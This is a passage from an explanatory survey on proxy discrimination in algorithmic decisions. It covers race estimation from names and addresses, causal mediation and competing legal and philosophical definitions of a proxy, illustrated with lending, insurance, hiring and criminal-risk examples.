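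A bank that penalized applicants from Black neighborhoods would make the same errors. It would miss most Black applicants in wealthy white areas and penalize white applicants in Black ones. The burden would fall mainly on Black applicants in Black neighborhoods, who may be poorer than Black applicants as a whole. An average correlation between address and race does not show this either.

Some of the errors come from the method rather than from a lack of information in names and addresses. When Argyle and Barber fed the BISG estimates into a second model along with other facts about the voters and their neighborhoods, the share of Black voters mislabeled in Florida fell from 33.5 to 23.1 percent. In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) compared BISG with a neural network developed by the company they work for, using 981,288 voters in three southern states. The network reads names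 letter by letter and uses public census data. Of the non-white voters it could score, BISG labeled 28.0 percent as white, while the neural network did so for 17.8 percent. The paper's first version gave BISG's figure as 41.8 percent, which they retracted because it came from a different experiment.

Uncommon surnames also cause errors. The Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames that occur at least 100 times, which cover about 90 percent of the population. For people with unlisted surnames, standard BISG relies on address alone. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, found that 16 to 18 percent of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina have an unlisted surname, compared with 6 to 11 percent of white voters. A given name can still reveal a good deal about race in these cases. Dasanaike and Imai trained a model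 on the first, middle and last names of two million voters in four other southern states. For voters with unlisted surnames in every racial group, it predicted race better than the four other methods they tried.

A language model can supply some of this knowledge without a table of names. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash for surnames typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, and kept 1,000 for each group. They combined these lists with census data on the racial makeup of city blocks, then tested the combination on a million voters from Florida and a million from North Carolina. The lists did nearly as well as the official surname table for white voters in both states and Hispanic voters in Florida. They did worse than the table for Black and Asian voters, but substantially better than address alone for every group.

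Surnames indicate some ethnic groups much more reliably than others. In Florida, 81 percent of voters with a surname on the Hispanic list are Hispanic, but only 25 percent of those with a surname on the Black list are Black, and only 17 percent of those with a surname on the Asian list are Asian. The Asian figure is low partly because the list includes Lee, which in Florida belongs mostly to white and Black voters. A language model that reads résumés that include names therefore gets a strong clue to some applicants' ethnicity and a weak clue to others'.

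### Schools and jobs

The share of a school's pupils who belong to each race directly measures how closely attending that school tracks race. But national counts of nearly single-race schools do not show how closely a school's name tracks race among a particular university's applicants, because those applicants are not a random sample of pupils.

In the Adult data, the mutual information between sex and occupation is 0.099, or 16 percent of the maximum. For sex and level of education, it is 0.005, less than 1 percent. As a rough guide, an employer's model could infer something about sex from the job titles in ordinary employment records, but almost nothing from level of education.

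Marital status scores 0.112, probably because of how the sample is composed. Every marriage legally recognized in the United States in 1994 joined one man and one woman, so in a representative sample being married should be a weak predictor of sex. But this dataset has more than eight husbands for every wife, so married people in it are much more likely than unmarried people to be men. A model trained on such data could learn to treat marriage as a sign of being male, and would then do badly on a more typical population.

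Some records of ordinary behavior reveal much more about protected traits. Weerts and colleagues point out that some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest meter, precisely enough to distinguish the men's bathroom from the women's. Visits to places of worship can reveal religion. A system that aims only to maximize clicks could end up using these locations if men and women, or members of different faiths, respond differently to its ads.

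### Joint proxies

BISG is a joint proxy, since name and address together predict race better than either alone. High school and zip code can be combined in the same way. Suppose the bank knows both for each applicant, and that the two are unrelated among people of the same race. An East High graduate has odds of nine to one of belonging to group B, or 90 percent. Living in the area that is 80 percent group B multiplies these odds by four, to 36 to one, or 97 percent. If the graduate lives in the other area, the odds fall to nine to four, or 69 percent.

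The bank's best guess still follows the school in every case, so its accuracy stays at 90 percent. But for the 74 percent of applicants whose school and zip code point to the same race, the guess is now right 97 percent of the time, and R-squared rises from 0.64 to 0.70. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that zip code adds nothing.

Real schools and zip codes overlap more than this, because children often attend school near home, so the second variable would usually add less. BISG also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Dasanaike and Imai note that this assumption probably fails for Asian Americans, since people of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese descent have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

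Two variables can also be an exact proxy together even if neither correlates with the trait on its own. Suppose a company gives men blue badges and women red ones at its first site, and does the reverse at its second. If the sites are the same size and each employs as many men as women, neither badge color nor site alone predicts sex, but together they identify every employee's sex. Tschantz gives an abstract version of this case and a more realistic example, in which the language a family speaks at home is a much better sign of whether they are immigrants once the country they live in is known.

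The former boys' school in Weerts and colleagues' example is a milder case. Suppose 40 of a company's employees attended it. The 20 older ones went there before it admitted girls, so they are all men, while the 20 younger ones are ten men and ten women. An employee who attended the school is 75 percent likely to be a man, and age alone may reveal nothing about sex, but an older former pupil is certainly a man. An auditor could add a column for "attended when the school was single-sex" and check it like any other, but it is difficult to think of this in advance.

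A model trained to predict the protected trait can find combinations of inputs that nobody thought to check, but only if it is flexible enough. For example, if the link between badge color and the trait depends on the site, a decision tree can learn the pattern, but a linear model that receives badge color and site as separate inputs cannot. A simple test model's failure to predict the trait is therefore only weak evidence that a more complex scoring model cannot infer it.

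Searching more widely brings the opposite risk. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and Weerts and colleagues warn that some will match the trait in a sample by chance. An auditor can guard against this by checking any suspicious combination on data from people not included in the search.

### Digital footprints

Device type and email provider often come up as possible stand-ins for race in lending. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, found that such data helped predict which customers of a German online shop would fail to pay. Lenders are therefore likely to want the data, but because the researchers did not measure race, their findings don't show how well either variable reveals it. A variable can predict default for many reasons, including income and age, so the link to race remains a conjecture until someone tests it on borrowers whose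 race is known. Even then, the result would apply to the country and period of the test, since the phones and email services people use differ between countries and change over time.

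## Correlation, common causes and mediation: why a variable tracks a protected trait

Two variables can be equally correlated with race for different reasons. One may affect whether people repay loans, while the other only indicates their race. R-squared doesn't distinguish between these cases, but many writers on discrimination think a bank is much more justified in using a variable that affects repayment. Telling the two apart requires assumptions about cause and effect, and people who agree on the data can still disagree about those assumptions.

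### Three patterns behind a correlation

Researchers draw causal assumptions as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In each of three simple graphs, a variable can both correlate with a protected trait and help predict the target.

The variable may be a by-product of the trait. Suppose landlords steer group B families into one part of a city, and group B applicants also repay less often for a reason unrelated to where they live. Group membership affects both zip code and repayment, but zip code does not affect repayment, so moving an applicant across town would not change their chance of repaying. The zip code would still help a model predict repayment, because it indicates the applicant's group.

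A mediator is a variable through which the trait affects the target. If employers pay group B workers less, and people with lower incomes miss more payments, group membership affects repayment through income. Income would help predict repayment even if everyone belonged to the same group.

A common cause can also produce the correlation. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, education weakens religious belief and also changes vocabulary. A hiring model that judges qualifications by the vocabulary of an application letter would then tend to give religious applicants lower scores, although religion and vocabulary don't affect each other. With race, the common cause has to be further in the past, because nothing in a person's life causes their race. A mill that recruited group B workers decades ago and then closed could explain both why most of a town's residents belong to group B and why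 their incomes are low.

A variable's name doesn't show which pattern applies. Zip code, for example, can be a by-product, a mediator or both at once. It is a by-product if an address has no effect on repayment, and a mediator if living in a certain area means longer commutes and more expensive insurance, which leave borrowers less money to repay the loan.

### The arithmetic of mediation

If a trait affects a target partly through a mediator, its total effect splits into two parts:

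total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

The indirect effect runs through the mediator. In a linear model, it equals the trait's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the target.

Suppose belonging to group B lowers income by $10,000 a year, and each $1,000 of income adds 0.5 points to a repayment score. The indirect effect through income is −10 × 0.5 = −5 points. If group B scores 5 points lower overall, the direct effect is zero and income fully mediates the gap. If group B scores 7 points lower, the direct effect is −2 points and income mediates 5/7 of the gap, or about 71 percent.

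"Direct" here means only that the effect does not run through income. The remaining 2 points might run through savings or another variable the analyst left out. The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. If group membership raised the score by 5 points directly and lowered it by 5 through income, the groups would have the same average score, and an analyst who compared only the averages would see no effect of group membership.

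### Adding the trait to the model

These patterns produce different results when an analyst controls for a variable, which means comparing people who are alike on it. Controlling for a full mediator reduces the trait's coefficient to zero. In the income example, members of the two groups who earn the same have the same average score. A pure proxy's coefficient falls to zero when the analyst controls for the trait. For example, East High graduates repay less often than West High graduates, but within either racial group, graduates of the two schools repay at the same rate.

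A common cause leaves a less tidy trace. Suppose half of all job applicants have more education, and their later performance averages 80 points, compared with 70 for the rest. An advanced vocabulary appears in the letters of 80 percent of the more educated and 20 percent of the less educated, while 40 percent and 60 percent respectively are religious. Within each level of education, religion and vocabulary are unrelated. The three cases then compare as follows, in points:

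| Variable (trait) | Gap between groups | Same gap, controlling for the variable | Difference the variable predicts | Same difference, controlling for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school (race) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Income (race) | 5 | 0 | 0.5 per thousand | 0.5 per thousand |
| Vocabulary (religion) | 2 | 1.3 | 6 | 5.8 |

Neither coefficient vanishes in the vocabulary case until the analyst adds education, and then both do.

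The regression shows that income helps predict repayment beyond what group membership predicts, but it does not prove that group membership lowers income. The results would be identical if a mill closure explained both the town's racial makeup and its wages. Establishing the direction of causation requires other evidence, such as knowledge of which variable came first.

In Fagan's bank example, surname changes and joint accounts are pure proxies because they stop predicting default once the statistician adds marital status to the model. Fagan's version can't be tested this way because the variables are perfectly collinear, but the test works if the records contain some errors. Suppose a fifth of borrowers are divorced, and 30 percent of them default, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The files show a surname change for 80 percent of divorced borrowers and 5 percent of the others.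 Borrowers with a surname change default at a rate of 26 percent and those without one at 11 percent, so the bank's model will penalize the change heavily. But divorced borrowers default at 30 percent and the others at 10 percent whether or not they changed their names, so the surname coefficient falls to zero when the model includes marital status.

In a real bank, closing a joint account might itself cause some defaults, if couples lose track of the automatic payments that came out of it. The closure would then mediate part of the effect of divorce, and the number of joint accounts would still predict default after the statistician added marital status to the model.

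### Prince and Schwarcz's definition

Prince and Schwarcz turn this test into a rule. On their definition, a neutral practice that burdens a protected group is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the decision-maker comes "at least in part" from that burden. They explain this in regression terms using their example of a life insurer that bases prices on membership in a Facebook group, which campaigns for African Americans to have access to genetic testing for BRCA variants. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model controlled for genetic risk, so the insurer is using it as a proxy for genetic information. Controlling for race would not make membership less predictive, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain racial differences in life expectancy. The insurer's prices therefore burden Black customers without being proxy discrimination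 by race.

The rule does not require the trait to be the ultimate cause of the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three ways in which a trait can come to be predictive:

- In causal proxy discrimination, the trait itself produces the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease does so almost without exception, and an insurer barred from using genetic tests might pick up visits to a support group's website instead.
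- In opaque proxy discrimination, the trait predicts the outcome through something nobody can yet measure well. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, so a car insurer without data on care will find stand-ins for sex useful. It may drop them once devices in cars record sudden stops.
- In indirect proxy discrimination, the trait tracks something measurable that the model happens to lack. If a job calls for tall people and the employer has no record of height, the model may use viewing habits on Netflix to infer sex, because sex predicts height.

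Real cases mix all three. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because of social roles that are hard to quantify, and partly because of measurable habits such as smoking.

Under this rule, a bank that scores applicants by income and a bank that scores them by high school can produce similar racial gaps but be judged differently. Suppose race affects repayment only through income. A bank that uses income is not engaging in proxy discrimination by race, because income predicts repayment equally well among people of the same race. A bank that has no income data and uses high school instead is engaging in proxy discrimination if the school helps predict repayment only because it reveals race.

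The words "at least in part" matter because a mediator can also act partly as a proxy. In the earlier example, group B scores 7 points lower, 5 through income and 2 directly. If the groups are the same size and incomes within each have a standard deviation of 5 thousand, a model without group membership gives each thousand of income 0.6 points instead of 0.5. The extra 0.1 arises because a low income suggests that the applicant belongs to group B, and it disappears when the analyst adds group membership to the model. On Prince and Schwarcz's definition, that part of income's weight is proxy discrimination.

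A partial drop, however, is weaker evidence than a complete one. Religion had no effect on performance, but the vocabulary coefficient still fell from 6 to 5.8 when religion entered the model, because both religion and vocabulary are associated with education. Weerts and colleagues read Prince and Schwarcz as classing the vocabulary case as ordinary indirect discrimination. That reading is reasonable because vocabulary's usefulness does not come from its link with religion. But an auditor without data on education would see only a small drop in the coefficient, and could not tell whether it came from a common cause or from an effect of the trait.

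### Proxy variables and resolving variables

Prince and Schwarcz's rule lets a bank use a full mediator. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) leave the modeler to decide whether to allow such a variable. The modeler can label a variable "resolving" if the trait influences it in a way the modeler accepts as non-discriminatory, or a "proxy" if it is a clearly observable effect of the trait that should not influence the prediction.

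Kilbertus and colleagues use graduate admissions at Berkeley as their main example. Women had a lower overall admission rate than men, but they had applied to more competitive departments, and their rate was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for department. If department choice is a resolving variable, it accounts for the gap. Kilbertus and colleagues define unresolved discrimination as the existence of a causal path from the trait to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving variable.

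They call this the skeptic's viewpoint because every path from the trait is suspect until someone justifies it. Under the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that the modeler has labeled a proxy. The two viewpoints therefore differ on variables that nobody has labeled. If race affects income, income affects a credit score, and nobody has labeled income, the skeptic finds discrimination and the benevolent observer does not.

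Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination in terms of intervention. A predictor R is free of it if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)).

The expression do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p instead of selecting people who already have that value. The definition therefore includes a proxy's effects on other inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives a high weight to years of programming experience and almost none to college major. Changing someone's major to computer science would also give them more programming experience, which would raise their score. If the modeler has labeled major a proxy for sex, the model discriminates through it despite major's negligible weight.

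This definition is also narrower than the statistical one because the trait must cause the proxy, directly or indirectly. Vocabulary therefore could not be a proxy for religion when education explains both.

The graph doesn't distinguish a proxy from a resolving variable. Both are effects of the trait, and the arrows into and out of department choice would be the same whether women chose freely or advisers steered them away from the departments with more places. Many people would accept department choice as an explanation in the first case but not the second. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis that incorporates the paper, describes the labeling as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

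Analysts also cannot determine the causal graph from the data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after a modeler has decided which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the observed distribution can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal graphs that generate exactly the same data, only one of which contains an unresolved path. Analysts can rule out such matches by assuming that effects never cancel exactly, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that designers of fair predictors often create these cancellations on purpose.

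### Is criminal history a proxy for race?

American courts and corrections agencies use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The tools generally omit race but include criminal history. Harcourt (2010), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, argued that risk had "collapsed into prior criminal history", which had itself become a proxy for race. He concluded that using the tools to reduce prison populations would worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. Harcourt (2015) repeated the argument under the same title and predicted a "ratchet effect" on people in the higher-risk categories that would harm their jobs, schooling and families.

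In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) tested the claim that criminal history is a proxy for race. They used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, an 18-point scale that federal probation officers complete when someone begins supervision. They matched each Black offender to a white offender of the same age, sex and type of offense, and followed all 33,074 people for at least a year. Black offenders scored 7.37 on average and white offenders 6.23. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the difference.

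Skeem and Lowenkamp used criteria that Helena Kraemer and colleagues had published in 2001 to decide whether criminal history was a proxy for race or a mediator. The criteria are which variable came first, whether the two correlate, and which predicts the outcome better. Race came first and had a correlation of 0.17 with criminal history. Criminal history would be a proxy only if race alone predicted rearrest as well as any combination of the two. But criminal history had a correlation of 0.21 with later arrest for a violent offense, compared with 0.05 for race. In the mediation analysis, the direct coefficient was 0.09 and the indirect coefficient 0.29, ignoring the signs, which depend on how race was coded. Criminal history therefore mediated 0.29 / 0.38, or 76 percent, of the total.

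These numbers refute the claim that criminal history predicts violent arrest only because it reveals race, but not Harcourt's prediction about prisons. A mediator, like a proxy, carries a group difference into the score, and criminal history carried most of the difference in this tool. Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that some uses of the scale might create disparate impact, and that relying heavily on criminal history in sentencing would add more to racial disparities than relying on other strong predictors.

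Criminal history could also be a partial proxy in a narrower sense. Yang and Dobbie (2020) write in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* that algorithms using race and its correlates, such as criminal history, have both direct and proxy effects. Because race still predicted violent arrest slightly after Skeem and Lowenkamp controlled for criminal history, a model without race would give criminal history a little too much weight, as in the income example with the 2-point direct effect.

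A harder problem is that arrests depend on police as well as on offenders. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, biased records could be predicting biased arrests. Skeem and Lowenkamp reply that they chose violent arrest as the outcome because police have less discretion over violent crime, and that victims' descriptions show about the same racial differences as arrest records do. They add that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both groups, and that other parts of the scale improved the prediction. This is a good defense of the outcome measure but a weaker defense of criminal history, which counts prior arrests of every kind, including drug arrests. Matching people by type of offense may also have removed part of the racial difference, since the gap in scores was 1.9 points without matching and 1.1 with it.

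Later research partly supports each side. In *How much does criminal history contribute to racial differences in arraignment outcomes?*, Grodensky, Silver and Demichele (2025) analyzed more than 15,000 cases in a large southeastern county. Courts there detained 24 percent of Black defendants and 21 percent of white defendants before trial, and criminal history accounted for the entire difference. Because the study measured judges' decisions rather than new offenses, it doesn't show whether criminal history predicts crime. It does support Harcourt's view that racial disparities enter decisions through criminal history.

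The prediction that risk tools would "unquestionably" worsen disparities has less support. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, a study of more than 650,000 cases, found that racial disparities in federal officers' detention recommendations fell by 75 percent between 2004 and 2024. The disparities dropped significantly after the officers fully adopted a risk assessment tool in 2011, and they stayed lower. Other changes in the same period may have contributed, and the study covered pretrial recommendations, whereas Harcourt was mainly concerned with prison sentences.

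### Unmeasured causes

Any estimate of mediation can be wrong if an unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the target. Suppose the true effect of income on the repayment score is 0.3 points per thousand. People from wealthy families tend to earn more and can also borrow from their parents in a bad month, so an analyst without data on family wealth overestimates the effect at 0.5. Multiplying by the income gap of 10 thousand, the analyst concludes that income explains the whole 5-point gap in scores. Income actually explains only 3 points, and the other 2 have different causes, which could include discrimination by the people who assign the scores.

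The same difficulty affects research on courts. Bushway, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes*, distinguish between the facts that ought to determine a case, those the law tells a court to consider, and those a researcher can observe. Researchers can control only for what they observe, which is often only part of what the judge knew. A racial gap that remains after these controls may come from bias or from something missing in the data, and a gap that disappears does not rule out bias.

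Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that associations do not establish causes, and say only that their results are what one would expect if race affected arrest through criminal history. An analyst can go a little further by calculating how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn the result. Prince and Schwarcz's test relies less on causal assumptions, since anyone can check whether a coefficient vanishes without knowing why, but explaining the result still requires them.

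### Whether race is a cause at all

Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu raise a more basic objection. A causal graph represents race or sex as a separate cause of effects such as income, neighborhood or choice of department. Using such a graph assumes that one could change the trait while holding the rest fixed, or cut an arrow without changing the trait. They argue that race and sex are social statuses, partly made up of many of their supposed effects. Being Black in America, in their account, partly consists of where people live, how police treat them and what others expect of them. Skin color without all of that is not what anyone means by race in a discrimination case. On this view, the question of how much of race's effect runs through neighborhood is badly formed, because neighborhood is part of what race is.

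Kilbertus and colleagues concede part of this. They describe interventions on race or gender as "notoriously difficult to conceptualize" and impossible to carry out in a randomized trial. They propose intervening instead on things a decision-maker can observe, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home. An experimenter can change the name on a résumé and see whether the score changes. But someone still has to decide which observable features count as effects of race, and Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection applies to that decision too.

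Another reply is that the cause lies in other people's behavior. Fagan gives the example that being African American causes a person, on average, to experience discrimination, which lowers their socioeconomic status. To avoid treating race as a force inside the person, one can say that employers and landlords respond to people they see as Black in ways that lower those people's incomes.

The arithmetic is still accurate as a description. The two groups in the income example have equal scores at equal incomes, and criminal history accounts for most of the association between race and violent arrest in Skeem and Lowenkamp's data. But if Kohler-Hausmann and Hu are right, the 76 percent figure does not measure a share of race's effect, and it gives no reason to treat the mediated part of a gap as separate from race and therefore harmless.

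### How a mediator carries discrimination forward

Even on the ordinary causal view, a mediator may carry earlier discrimination into a new decision. Suppose employers' underpayment of group B caused the $10,000 difference in income. Income is then a full mediator, the bank's score is accurate, and income passes the control-for-the-trait test. Group B applicants still score 5 points lower because of that underpayment. If the bank charges them higher interest, they will have less money left, which may lower their next score as well.

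Arrest records add a measurement problem. A low income makes a loan harder to repay whatever its cause, but an arrest only partly reflects what a person did. If two groups commit the same number of offenses, but police make arrests for 20 percent of one group's offenses and 30 percent of the other's, the second group will have 50 percent more arrests for the same behavior. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) summarizes research suggesting that minority groups face disparate treatment at several stages, from the initial 911 call through policing to sentencing. Each stage can add to the record that a later model uses.

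Rules that officials apply evenly can have the same result. Bushway and colleagues give the example of federal guidelines from the 1980s that punished crack cocaine offenses far more harshly than powder cocaine offenses. Dealers can make crack from powder, and there was no good reason for the difference in punishment. Black defendants were much more likely to face crack charges, so judges who followed the guidelines without regard to race gave them longer sentences on average.

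Education played this part in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores in a state whose segregated schools had given Black pupils an inferior education. The Supreme Court wrote that an employer may not keep neutral practices that "freeze" the status quo left by earlier discrimination. But Duke Power lost because it had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. If the requirements had measured ability to do the work, schooling would have been a genuine mediator, and the company would have had a much stronger case for keeping them.

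## Rival accounts of when a correlated variable counts as a proxy

Income, zip code and high school all correlate with race, but people who agree on the size of each correlation still disagree about which of them are proxies for it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (a 2024 talk published as a journal article in 2025) that we must first settle what makes a variable a proxy. Until a bank knows that, it can't remove the proxies from its model.

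Hellman sorts existing accounts of proxies into three types. Statistical accounts define a proxy by its correlation with the trait, historical accounts by the past discrimination behind that correlation, and intentional accounts by the decision-maker's reason for choosing the variable. She compares them using two imaginary cases.

In "Facebook Group", the law bars life insurers from using genetic information, so an insurer leaves genetic test results out of its pricing model. But the model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In "Unintentional Redlining", a bank trains a model on data without racial labels. The model uses zip codes to predict repayment and, as a result, excludes a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers, although nobody at the bank had a racial purpose.

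### Statistical accounts

The simplest statistical account counts any variable that correlates strongly enough with the trait. An auditor can apply it using data alone, without investigating motives or local history. But someone has to choose how strong the correlation must be, and in which direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a hiring model that marks down graduates of five women's colleges. Nearly all those graduates are women, but the people who did not attend these colleges include both women and men. Attendance therefore counts as a proxy for sex only if a one-way substitute is enough.

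The choice of cutoff matters in Hellman's cases too. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 10,000 customers carry the disease gene, and 25 customers belong to the Facebook group, of whom 20 are carriers and 5 are relatives who do not carry the gene. The correlation between membership and carrying the gene is 0.40. A zip code that separates two racial groups 80 to 20 has a correlation of 0.6 with race. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore count the zip code as a proxy and exclude the Facebook group, even though a member is 80 times as likely as the average customer to carry the gene.

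Prince and Schwarcz avoid the cutoff by asking whether a variable is useful because it reveals the trait. By this test, membership of the Facebook group is a proxy. The argument for this account is that if a society forbids the use of sex even where it is predictive, it has the same reason to forbid variables that are predictive only because they reveal sex. Otherwise the ban would achieve very little.

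Hellman objects that Prince and Schwarcz's account would not count the zip code in Unintentional Redlining as a proxy, because zip codes also correlate with wealth and income and so would still predict repayment among people of the same race. But Hellman assumes that a proxy's predictive power must come only from the protected trait, whereas Prince and Schwarcz write "at least in part".

Whether a variable counts as a proxy can depend on whether the definition says "only" or "at least in part." Suppose 80 percent of applicants in one area belong to group B, and that 82 percent of group B and 86 percent of group A repay there. In another area, 20 percent of applicants belong to group B, and 88 percent of group B and 92 percent of group A repay. The areas' overall repayment rates are 82.8 and 91.2 percent, so a model that has only zip codes scores them 8.4 points apart. Among people of the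 same race, the difference between the areas is 6 points. The remaining 2.4 points come from the zip code's correlation with race. The zip code is therefore not a proxy under the "only" version, but under the "at least in part" version it is a proxy to the extent of those 2.4 points.

Hellman's objection still partly applies to the weaker version, which doesn't cover the other six points. If the areas differ in wealth because segregation kept group B families out of the richer one, many people would want an account of proxies to cover those points too.

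### Historical accounts

Hellman once proposed, and then criticized, the view that a variable is a proxy if it correlates with the trait and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. This view fits Unintentional Redlining well because housing discrimination helped to produce the connection between zip code and race. The zip code therefore counts as a proxy no matter how well it predicts repayment within each group.

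The historical account probably does not cover the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease and their families and friends would want to share their experiences even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

This account also covers much more than zip codes. Hellman notes that income would count as a proxy for race if past discrimination explains whom it picks out. The same reasoning could extend to wealth, education and credit history. If a bank had to justify using each of these as it would justify using race, it would have few ways left to judge whether a borrower can repay. Supporters of the account can accept this result, but they then need another way to separate acceptable proxies from unacceptable ones.

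### Intentional accounts

On an intentional account, a variable becomes a proxy when a decision-maker chooses it to select people with the trait. Hellman finds this view in American constitutional law, including the Supreme Court's decision on the preference for veterans. Much of the account's appeal comes from cases in which the correlation is weak. Suppose an employer who wants fewer women on the staff rejects applicants who mention a hobby slightly more popular with women. The employer is trying to discriminate by sex, even though the correlation would fall below any sensible cutoff and past discrimination may have nothing to do with it.

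Neither of Hellman's two cases involves a proxy on this account, because nobody chose the Facebook group or the zip code for what it reveals. Hellman points out that machine learning would involve almost no proxies unless a person deliberately directed a system to use one. A company could avoid the charge of using proxies by letting software choose its variables and never looking at the result.

There is also disagreement about whether intention alone is enough. A university might favor applicants whose parents did not attend college because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. In a July 2025 memorandum that Hellman cites, US Attorney General Pam Bondi calls neutral criteria that function as proxies unlawful if an institution adopts them to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. Others would require an intention to harm the group, which this university lacks.

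The accounts give the following verdicts on Hellman's two cases:

| Account | Facebook group | Zip code, no racial purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical: strong correlation | Depends on the cutoff | Depends on the cutoff |
| Statistical: predictive only because it reveals the trait | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Statistical: predictive partly because it reveals the trait | Proxy | Partly a proxy |
| Historical | Probably not a proxy | Proxy |
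| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

The intentional account handles the employer with the hobby rule better than a correlation cutoff or a historical account would, although it looks useless in this table.

### Johnson's case against correlation

Johnson defends a historical account that drops correlation. On this account, a decision-maker uses a feature as a proxy when discrimination against the protected class began a causal chain that explains why the feature picks out the people it does. The subtitle of Johnson's talk, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", means that proxies need not be deliberate but are intentional in the philosopher's sense of being about something. For example, a zip code can be about race even if nobody using it has race in mind.

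Johnson calls the focus on statistical correlation "a red herring", in a passage that Hellman quotes. On Johnson's account, a variable appears to be able to serve as a proxy for race even if it no longer correlates with race. Suppose a lender in 1960 refused applicants from certain streets because group B families lived there. The lender later copied the list of streets into its software, and nobody has revised it since. Group B families have moved away, and the streets now have the same racial makeup as the rest of the city, so an address there reveals nothing about race. The software still rejects the streets' residents because of the lender's earlier discrimination against group B.

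If this is right, there is little point in working out whether a variable is a perfect or an imperfect substitute. The streets have no value as a substitute but still count as proxies. The factory's changing rooms match sex exactly but may not count, since the factory could have separated them for privacy rather than to discriminate.

Both results are hard to accept. The residents whom the lender now rejects are no more likely than anyone else in the city to belong to group B, so it is odd to say the rule discriminates against group B today. It may be better to call it a senseless rule with a racist origin. If the factory's promotion model took points off everyone who used room 1, it would penalize every man and no woman. An account of proxies that did not cover this case would miss the clearest example.

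Johnson has a possible answer to the changing-room case. The talk's abstract describes another way an algorithm can reason with proxies, in which it explicitly represents the protected trait and the result is ordinary discrimination. A model that had in effect inferred everyone's sex from the rooms might fit this description. But the most obvious reason to say it represents sex is that the rooms match sex so closely, so correlation would still matter, at least as a sign of what the model represents.

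Hellman also worries about Johnson's method. Johnson aims to describe what proxies are, but is guided by moral intuitions about particular cases, assuming that a morally dubious case must involve a robust connection to the protected class. Hellman suspects that this method identifies variables that people think the law should treat like race, rather than variables that are about race.

### Tschantz's survey of definitions

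Johnson assumes that only one account of proxies is correct. Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier work and concluded that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition. The term covers several related concerns, each of which deserves attention.

Tschantz breaks the definitions into elements, including proxy capacity, proxy use, whether the model avoids using the trait itself, and whether its outputs are associated with the trait. Some writers require only capacity to call a variable a proxy. Datta and colleagues also require use. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy for deciding which disparate-impact cases to bring, recast in these terms, combines capacity, use and a difference in outcomes. Prince and Schwarcz require that the model use the variable because of its capacity.

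These definitions can classify the same column of data differently. If a bank stores zip codes but its model does not use them, they are proxies only under the capacity definition. If the model starts to use them, they may also be proxies under Datta and colleagues' definition. They are still not proxies under Prince and Schwarcz's definition if they help the model only because they reveal local insurance costs.

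Tschantz also separates replacing a trait in a model from carrying information about it, two ideas that the word "substitute" tends to blur. Suppose a driving test and a driver's sex both predict accidents, but the test results are unrelated to sex. Either would make a car insurer's model accurate enough, but the test costs more, so the insurer will use it only if the law bars the use of sex. The test then replaces sex in the model but reveals nothing about it, so it has no capacity and Tschantz would not call it a proxy. Conversely, some learning algorithms give weight to every permitted input that correlates with the target. Such a model might use zip code because of its connection with race, but it would do so even if it had race as well, so zip code would not be replacing race.

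None of Tschantz's elements concerns how a correlation arose, so a historical account would need another element. The survey does not refute Johnson, who could reply that the other definitions are mistaken. But anyone who says so has to explain what makes one definition right and the others wrong.

### "Proxy" as a verdict

Hellman argues that no single definition of "proxy" is correct as a description of the world. People use the word for statistical, historical and intentional connections, and all three uses are legitimate. Lawyers and regulators, however, want to know whether they should treat a variable as if it were the protected trait. Hellman calls a variable that should be treated this way a normative proxy. Using a normative proxy is not necessarily wrong, because even using race is occasionally permissible.

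Hellman supports this with an example about voting. A club lets absent members appoint another member to vote for them, whether or not the two usually agree. If the club's president chose the stand-in instead, and the absent member had no control over the vote, the rules might still call the stand-in a proxy. But Hellman thinks no one should treat the stand-in's vote as the member's, because a vote is supposed to express the member's own choice. Who counts as a proxy depends on the purpose of voting, just as which variables count as proxies depends on what is wrong with discrimination.

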